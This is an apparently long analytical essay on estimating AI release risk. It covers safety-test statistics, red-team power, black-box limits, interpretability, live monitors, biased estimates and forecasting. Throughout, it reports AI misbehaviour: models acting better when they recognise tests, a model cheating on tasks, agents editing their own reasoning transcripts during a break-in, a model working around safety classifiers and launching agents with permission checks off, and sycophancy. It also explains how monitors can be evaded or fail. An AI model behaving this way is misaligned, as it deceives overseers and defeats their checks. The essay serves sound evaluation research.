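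Kaur applied these standards to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. Seven of the eight meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none does at 1 in 1,000. Kaur therefore disagrees both with companies that treat any clean result as reassurance and with critics who think such tests are nearly worthless. Kaur assumed these harm rates because companies have published few real ones, but modest errors in them would not matter because the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is so wide.

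By the same arithmetic, a harmful answer can be evidence that a model is safer. If dangerous models fail on 1 prompt in 100, a dangerous model should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a model that gives only one is probably the safer kind. If they fail on 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the dangerous output, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

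Even very large tests are inadequate for the rarest harms. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger once the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody has measured how often help with biological weapons occurs, so Kaur doesn't claim that it is that rare, but recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence wherever it might be that rare.

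Showing that a safeguard works takes more evidence than showing that failures are rare. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguard halved a failure rate of 1 in 100. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, the chance is 23%, so a developer that halved its actual risk would probably be unable to prove it.

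### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

Prompts from a fixed list are a weak test because both kinds of model nearly always pass them. A skilled red team may do much better. Let q1 be the chance that a testing procedure draws a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. When the procedure fails to find anything, it multiplies the odds of danger by

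(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

Suppose a team can break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take roughly 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a harmful response. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and no real team has been shown to reach them.

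A different team might break 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. It would seem just as capable, but one failed attack by this team cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by only a third, and five failed attacks are slightly weaker evidence than one by the first team. If it broke 90% of both kinds, its failures would provide no evidence. Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed. To interpret a failed attack, a developer also needs to know how often the same team succeeds against models that are safe enough.

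An adaptive attack counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses. In the competition that Anthropic cited for Fable 5, people made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants used what they learned from each attempt in the next, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of people or teams than to the number of prompts. The result therefore doesn't establish a failure rate below 1 in 33,000, the bound that dividing 3 by 100,000 would give if every attempt were independent.

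A developer can estimate q1 by running the procedure on a model that it knows to be dangerous, which Kaur calls a positive control. Companies often build such models but almost never publish the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a partial substitute. The company built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the system's findings with those from bounties paid to outsiders between April and September 2026. Its goal was for the system to match or exceed all the participants combined, and in October it said it had met this goal. That is good evidence that the system is at least as thorough as a few hundred motivated people, but it doesn't provide an estimate of q1, because the comparison can't reveal weaknesses that both the system and the people missed.

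### A limit on black-box testing

In a black-box test, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on what such a test can establish when dangerous situations are rare in testing but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on very few snowy days and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

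The proof compares two models, one safe and one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, which form its trigger. The trigger comes up in a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of real uses. After m random test prompts, the chance that the tester has never seen the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m, and in that case the two models have given the same answers. It follows that, for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the harm in real use will be wrong on average by at least

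(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is how much more harmful the model is when triggered.

Suppose one model is harmless and another causes harm whenever a trigger appears. The trigger appears in 1 test prompt in 100,000 but in 10% of real uses, so the second model does harm in 10% of real uses. After 10,000 test prompts, there is a 90% chance that the trigger has never appeared. Any statistical method for estimating the risk will therefore have an average error of at least about 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the models, which is about 23 times a risk line of 0.1%. If the trigger appeared in 1 test prompt in 1,000, 2,996 prompts would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing it, in line with the rule of three.

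In the worst case, choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help a tester find the trigger. If the triggering inputs follow no pattern, each new prompt has the same small chance of being one, whatever the tester has learned so far.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the two models are indistinguishable away from the trigger and that the tester has no access to the model's internals or to data from real use. Srivastava chose models that are as hard to test as possible and says that ordinary trained models need not be like this. A real model with a dangerous habit may well show signs of it elsewhere, which a good red team looks for. The theorem rules out a guarantee from black-box tests alone, but it does not show how often such tests go wrong.

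### Models that recognise a test

If a model misbehaved only when it believed its situation was real, almost any test would miss the misbehaviour, because that trigger would be nearly absent from testing and nearly always present in use. *Evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, does not distort measurement if the model behaves the same way regardless, but a model that behaves better in tests will make its developer's risk estimate too low.

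The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 1 time in 100 when it thinks the situation is real. Its failure rate in tests will be 1 in 1,000, a tenth of its rate in use. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure then provides only as much evidence as 300 trials the model doesn't recognise, because it never misbehaves in the other 2,700.

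To find out how large the error is, researchers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested and measure the effect. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it runs, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular ideas. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns that distinguish artificial scenarios from realistic ones, then suppressed those patterns while the model went through scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved more in some of these scenarios, according to the model's system card, so its ordinary test results had somewhat understated its tendency to misbehave.

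The experiment is valuable because it measures a change in behaviour. If suppression raised the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 4% in some test, the developer would have reason to multiply its estimate for that test by at least four. But suppression may remove only part of the awareness, or disturb something else the model needs to behave well. Researchers therefore have to compare the effect with that of suppressing unrelated patterns.

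Anthropic's later figures describe awareness in more detail, but not its effect. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used interpretability tools to look for test awareness in the transcripts of its automated behaviour audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema fairly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure alone isn't enough to correct a risk estimate, because the model's choices might have been better, worse or no different in a real situation.

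*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that did measure a change in behaviour, by altering the prompt instead of the activations. The researcher gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models on the researcher's wider set of tempting tasks. It still cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap.

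The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The large effect comes from a single task, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from letting it work this out for itself. Still, a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence in place would have underestimated the cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The same check on the previous model would have suggested that the problem was negligible, so a developer can't safely apply one model's correction to the next.

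### What interpretability adds

Interpretability lets a tester look for things that don't show up in what a model does or says. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two language models: the first turns an activation from the model under study into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, which pushes the first model to include whatever information the activation contains.

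The researchers used the tool in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. A tester who had read only the transcripts would have missed these cases. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

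In principle, evidence of this kind could be as informative as thousands of clean prompts. Suppose an internal check found hidden bad intentions in 90% of the models that had them and raised a false alarm in 10% of those that didn't. One clean check would then be as informative as one failed attack by the better red team above. But nobody knows these rates for real models. Researchers can measure them on models they have deliberately made dangerous, but a flaw that arose by accident might look different inside the model. Kaur calculates the value of clean prompts and leaves the same calculation for interpretability to future work.

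The descriptions may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they checked their main findings with independent methods. Such checks work well for a specific suspicion, such as whether the model recognised a particular test, but much less well for the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous, because there is no specific finding to check.

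A complete account of how a model works would support such a claim, and for years producing one was the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In December 2026, the team's Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Developers deciding whether to release a model therefore shouldn't expect interpretability to certify it as safe any time soon, but they can expect answers to narrower questions.

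Those narrower questions are becoming more important, partly because testers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and that reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

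The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much can depend on a written record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Nobody could ask the main model new questions, and the published reports mention no analysis of its internals. Such an analysis would have given the investigators a source that the agents had not edited. It is unclear whether it would have worked, because Google DeepMind's researchers say that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complicated settings.

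### When the same tool becomes a mitigation

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for a particular signal in a model's activations. In September 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents them as fast enough to use in real time. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.)

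Such a probe is measurement work when a developer runs it on test transcripts and uses the results to decide on a release, but it is a mitigation when it runs while people use the system and an alert stops the model before it does damage. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as detection that triggers an automatic safeguard or human review.

How much a monitor lowers the actual risk depends on how many dangerous actions it catches and how many of those are stopped in time. Suppose a system has an actual risk of 1 in 500 without its monitor, and the monitor catches 80% of the dangerous actions. If someone stops every one of those in time, the risk falls to 1 in 2,500. If half of the alerts arrive too late, it falls only to about 1 in 830. If the monitor is off, the risk remains 1 in 500, however well the monitor did in tests.

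OpenAI was in the last position in July 2026. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, OpenAI states that the monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this incident, and a monitor may do worse on an attack nobody has seen before.

Live monitoring can also measure risk, and on a larger scale than any test before release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs. By the rule of three, a test would need about 30,000 independent tasks to have a 95% chance of showing something that happens once in 10,000. The monitored tasks were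 also real work, so the model was less likely to be behaving well just for a test.

The same monitoring found no long-term deception and no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. This is limited evidence that neither occurred, because monitoring can miss instances of both. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

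False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so staff will have to review more than 100 alerts for each dangerous task they find. They may start to skim, or the developer may raise the threshold for an alert and miss more dangerous tasks.

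Developers could also make a monitor unreliable by training against it. If they train a model until a probe stops raising alerts, they may have removed the behaviour, or they may have taught the model to produce it without the signal the probe detects. In the second case, the probe would miss the behaviour both before release and during use.

Anthropic already bases some of its live monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The rule of three also applies to tests of a monitor. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous actions, the developer would have to stage about 300 realistic, independent ones, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

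## Allowing for risk estimates that are too low

Most of the calculations so far assume that the developer's risk estimate is right on average. If the estimate is consistently too low, a developer that follows its release rule exactly will still release systems whose risk is over its line. Better mitigations may not help, because the developer will respond by expanding deployment based on the same wrong estimate.

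### Actual risk under a biased estimate

The *bias factor*, b, is the actual risk divided by the estimated risk. If a developer expands until its estimated risk equals its line, L, then

actual risk = b × estimated risk = bL

With b = 5 and a line of 0.1%, the actual risk is 0.5%.

The earlier formula for mitigations, risk = hC/S, helps explain where the extra risk comes from. C is still the number of users in millions, and h is still 1 in 1,000. Suppose the safety level S is really 1 but the developer believes it is 5. It then takes on five million users before its estimated risk reaches the line, when it should have stopped at one million.

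| | Actual S | Believed S | Users (millions) | Estimated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Mitigation doubles safety | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Better measurement removes the bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The mitigation lets the developer double its users and leaves the actual risk at 0.5%. Removing the bias cuts the actual risk to 0.1%, but the developer has to give up four fifths of its users.

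This result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the acceptable-risk line limits deployment. If customer demand limits it instead, and a developer has an estimated risk of 0.01% and an actual risk of 0.05%, a mitigation that halves the risk lowers the actual risk to 0.025%. Correcting the estimate doesn't reduce the risk, because 0.05% is still below the line.

This result also depends on the developer expanding deployment until its estimated risk reaches the acceptable line. If doubling S led it to take on only 1.4 times as many users, the actual risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.35%. Even then, S would have to increase 25-fold to do as much good as removing the bias. The developer must also be able to cut back deployment when its risk estimate rises, which it can't do if it has already published the model's weights.

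Finally, b has to stay the same as the developer expands. If more capable systems are harder to assess, b might rise from 5 to 7 when a mitigation lets the developer release one. The actual risk would then rise from 0.5% to 0.7%, even though the mitigation works.

Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel out. Suppose a developer's risk estimates are five times too low for half its systems and five times too high for the other half. When its estimates are at the line, the actual risk averages (5 + 0.2)/2, or 2.6, times what the line allows.

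### Overrating a mitigation

A developer that overrates a mitigation raises its bias factor. Suppose a developer has one million users and correctly estimates its risk at 0.1%, exactly at its line. It adds a misuse classifier that it believes stops 90% of attacks but that actually stops 60%. The estimated risk falls to 0.01%, so the developer concludes that it can serve ten million users. With one million users, the actual risk would have fallen to 0.04%. With ten million, it is 0.4%, four times what it was before the developer added the classifier.

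In general, the bias factor for a safeguard is the share of attacks that really get through divided by the share that the developer thinks get through:

b = (1 − actual effectiveness) / (1 − believed effectiveness)

Small errors therefore matter most for the strongest safeguards. If a developer believes a classifier stops 99% of attacks and it actually stops 98%, b is 2. If the developer believes it stops 50% and it actually stops 49%, b is only 1.02. A safeguard that isn't running stops no attacks, as happened when Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its contractors. If a developer believes a classifier stops 75% of attacks but it is off, b is 4.

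### A test that misses more than the developer thinks

Bias also matters when the developer can't adjust the size of a release and only decides whether to go ahead. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the test caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. Suppose it actually catches only 40% of dangerous models, but the developer still believes it catches 80%.

If the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, the developer would have held it back without the test. With the flawed test:

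- Dangerous and passes: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Safe and passes: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Passes: 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.84
- Dangerous, given a pass: 0.12 / 0.84 = 14.3%

The expected risk of a model that passes is 0.143 × 1% + 0.857 × 0.01%, or about 0.15%. This is over the 0.1% line, but the developer believes the risk is 0.062% and releases the model.

If the model had only a 5% chance of being dangerous, the developer would have released it even without a test. With the test, the chance that the model is dangerous and passes is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, and the chance that it is safe and passes is 85.5%. The risk to the public is 0.03 × 1% + 0.855 × 0.01%, or 0.039%. That is twice the developer's own estimate, but well below the 0.060% without any test.

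| Chance of danger | Default | Risk to the public without the test | If the test catches 80% | If it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 0.060% | 0.019% | 0.039% |
| 20% | Hold | 0 | 0.047% | 0.127% |

False reassurance does the most harm when the developer would otherwise have been cautious. If the developer would have released the model anyway, even a very poor test can't raise the risk unless the developer relaxes some other precaution because of it.

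The damage in the second case comes from the developer's mistaken belief about the test. A developer that knew the test caught only 40% of dangerous models would calculate the 0.15% and hold the model back despite the pass. At a 20% chance of danger, a test has to catch at least 64% of dangerous models before a pass justifies a release.

The developer is unlikely to notice the problem from its ordinary results. It expects 76% of such models to pass, and 84% do. Even if it knew that exactly a fifth of its models were dangerous, it would have to test about 160 models to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

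### How choosing among estimates makes them too low

Risk estimates can be too low even when nothing is wrong with the test. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate favours it.

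In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

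A developer might train three versions of a model with the same actual risk and release the one with the lowest estimate. As in the section on release rules, the developer is 95% sure that the actual risk is at most *f* times its best estimate. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the lowest estimate is typically too low by a factor of 1.8 when *f* is 3, and by a factor of 3.3 when *f* is 10. With thirty versions, the average error rises to about two standard deviations, which is a factor of about 4 when *f* is 3.

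Choosing the version with the lowest estimate is still sensible. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value, not the decision itself. A developer makes this mistake when it compares that estimate with its acceptable-risk line.

Even a developer with only one candidate has this problem. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) showed that when people choose something because its estimate passed a threshold, they systematically overvalue it. An acceptable-risk line is such a threshold. Suppose the actual risks of a developer's finished systems are centred on the line and vary as much as the errors in measuring them. About half the systems will have estimates below the line. With an *f* of 3, those estimates are typically too low by a factor of about 1.5, and a quarter of the released systems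 are actually over the line. The estimates for the other half are typically too high by the same factor, but the developer never finds out because it doesn't release those systems.

Repeating a test until the system passes is another form of selection. If a test misses 20% of dangerous models and the developer allows three independent tries, the chance that a dangerous model passes at least once is

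1 − 0.8³ = 49%

If a model initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, its expected risk after passing is 0.12%, which is over the acceptable-risk line. A developer that looks only at the successful attempt will estimate the risk at 0.062%. If it counted every result, it would see that a model flagged twice before passing has a 78% chance of being dangerous.

Retesting is legitimate when engineers have fixed something since the last test. It also does less harm when the test's errors are the same every time. If a dangerous model that fails once will always fail, it is no more likely to pass in three tries than in one. But if results vary randomly, a team that keeps retesting is more likely to get a passing result for a dangerous model, even if nobody intends to cheat.

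Selection also happens across companies. Suppose five developers each assess a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the others can't undo that release by being careful.

If the five companies exchanged results and released only when at least three of the five assessments cleared the model, the chance of a false clearance would fall to just under 1%, assuming their errors are independent. If all five used the same test, and that test had a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance would stay at 10%, because five matching results would be no better evidence than one. When the test did miss the danger, all five companies would release at once.

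### How much capability tests have missed

Developers often make the same error of stopping a test too early. A model needs many steps to attack a computer network or solve a long problem, and testers usually cap the number of tokens it can use. If the model runs out of tokens, it fails the task, even if it could have finished with more.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks, by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models manage tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer testing with the smaller budget would therefore have understated this measure by a factor of seven. One simulated attack on a corporate network takes a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than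 30 million tokens.

An attacker could easily afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If harm were proportional to the success rate, the bias factor would be 6.

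A sevenfold error in task length doesn't by itself mean a sevenfold error in risk. Tests with either budget would show that the model can carry out a dangerous attack that takes an expert ten minutes, and neither would show that it can carry out one that takes a month. The error in risk is large for attacks of intermediate length, such as ten hours, where the model usually fails with the small budget and usually succeeds with the large one.

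The gains also vary widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published compute budgets with much larger ones, letting models submit repeated answers and summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields. They rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test for which typical budgets are already large, and hardly at all on HealthBench, a medical test.

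Some of these gains came from telling the model whether its answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback quickly, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but somebody trying to grow a virus may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed. The cyber results may therefore be a poor guide to how far biology tests understate risk.

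A larger token budget doesn't always help, even in hacking. In the tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit, but simulating larger budgets improved its success rate on a standard set of hacking tasks only negligibly. Because a model can hit its limit without being held back much by it, testers have to raise the budget and see whether the score changes. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

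Newer models tend to gain more from larger budgets, which makes bias harder to correct. AISI found that raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete from 40 minutes to 4 hours. That is a factor of six, compared with seven at the current frontier. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on FrontierMath, two older models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that measured its bias factor on last year's model could therefore correct too little for this year's. This trend also breaks the assumption that b stays constant, in the direction that makes mitigations less effective.

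AISI still limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The limit also makes progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer using the lower limit would underestimate both how capable its model is and how soon the next one might cross a threshold.

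Tokens are only part of the problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises earlier work in which METR found that, on some tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability mattered much more than which version of the model they tested. A developer may therefore miss more ability by using last year's tools than by testing last year's model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a well-known example of a release that had favourable tests but a bad outcome. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

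OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. The company's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and none of the tests that could affect a launch measured it. OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the favourable test results.

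The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test probably would not have helped. People often like being flattered, so a test that measured whether users liked the model could score sycophancy as an improvement. More users would have made that result more precise but no less biased. For this update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test used the same type of rating. If training pushed the model towards answers that users rated too highly, the test was likely to overrate them too.

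OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes might have caused the problem in combination. A developer that adds up the estimated risks of separate changes can miss such interactions, so it also needs to test the finished system.

OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and conflicts with good numbers. This is a reasonable response to this failure, but if testers often feel that harmless updates are slightly off, the company will hold many of them back. The case is also much milder than the catastrophes that acceptable-risk lines mainly concern. The harm was visible within days and OpenAI could withdraw the model, but a developer can't count on either with a biological weapon.

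### Shrinking estimates towards past experience

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each new estimate with what the developer knew beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The starting belief, or prior, might come from similar systems. If both the prior and the error in the new estimate are lognormal, the corrected best estimate is

ln(corrected) = w × ln(new estimate) + (1 − w) × ln(prior)

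where w is the weight on the new estimate. It equals the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new estimate's error, so a more precise test gets more weight.

Suppose similar systems have a typical risk of 0.2%, and a test puts the new one at 0.05%. If the prior and the test are equally uncertain, the weight on the test, w, is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 0.1%, exactly at the acceptable-risk line. If the test's error has half the standard deviation of the prior, w is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 0.066%. A developer can therefore gain some margin below the line by improving its test.

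This correction removes the bias from selection only if the prior is right. Suppose similar systems have a typical risk of 0.8%, so that the corrected estimate with equal weights should be 0.2%. If the developer instead uses a prior of 0.2%, its corrected estimate will be too low by a factor of two, compared with a factor of four without any correction. The formula also cannot detect a test that understates the risk of every system, because it assumes that the test's errors are equally likely in either direction.

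Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this kind reduced bias in real evaluations at Meta, and worked well even when some of its assumptions were substantially wrong. That is encouraging for common outcomes, where a company has many past results to check a prior against. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so their priors for those must come mostly from expert judgement.

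When the prior favours holding back, a developer should want a clearly favourable result before it releases anything. Rasmusen (1992) similarly concluded that managers should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than the status quo if their valuations are noisy and a random innovation would be worse. Firms that are already successful should require a larger apparent improvement because they have more to lose. The drawback of this correction is that they adopt fewer innovations.

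### Testing the test on known flaws

Positive controls, which are deliberately dangerous models, can show whether a test catches 80% of dangerous models. This takes far fewer models than monitoring the ordinary pass rate. Suppose the developer builds ten positive controls and trusts the test only if it catches at least seven. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models will meet this threshold 88% of the time, while one that catches 40% will meet it only about 5% of the time.

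In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the model does not admit to when asked. They also built an AI agent that investigates the models with different sets of tools. Its success rate varied greatly with how the researchers had trained in the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to catch than models trained on demonstrations, and further training against confession made the behaviour harder to find.

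A catch rate therefore applies to a particular kind of flaw. If a developer tries its test only on the easy models, it may conclude that the test catches 80% of flaws when it catches only 40% of those that arise by accident. The harder models are a better basis for a cautious estimate.

The investigators also should not know which models are flawed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models and trained some of them to hide their abilities on certain tests. The rest were decoys that behaved in confusing ways but did not hide their abilities. A second team had to work out which were which. Including decoys lets researchers count the second team's false alarms as well as its correct detections.

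### Getting a second, independent assessment

Any safety argument may contain a mistake that its makers have missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

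The same correction can matter at a line of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at 0.02%, but the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.118%, which is over the line. The 10% is invented, but mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers never need a retraction.

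A second argument helps if it can fail only for different reasons. If it also gives 0.02% and has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the overall risk falls to 0.03%. But if half of each argument's 10% comes from an assumption they share, the overall risk falls only to about 0.07%. An outside team that reruns the developer's tests with the same tools and token limit will catch calculation errors, but it needs its own methods to catch the effect of the token limit.

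### Checking forecasts against real use

The most direct way to measure b is to record a risk estimate before each release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Doing this with disasters themselves is far too slow, as the rule of three implies. Over 100 releases with an estimated risk of 0.1% each, the chance of no disaster is 90% if the estimates are right and still 61% if b is 5.

Developers can check their estimates much sooner for common kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the company measures the same rates in real use. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at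 the actual rates.

Most forecasts across several models in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, so b was about 21.

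Comparing the two figures also let Williams and colleagues look for the cause of the error. They ran the released model through the simulation on its own real conversations and still got the wrong rates, so the main problem was a difference between the simulation and the real service rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference.

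Overall, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last. Where rates had changed by at least half, its forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need a forecast in such cases, because the old rate would be misleading.

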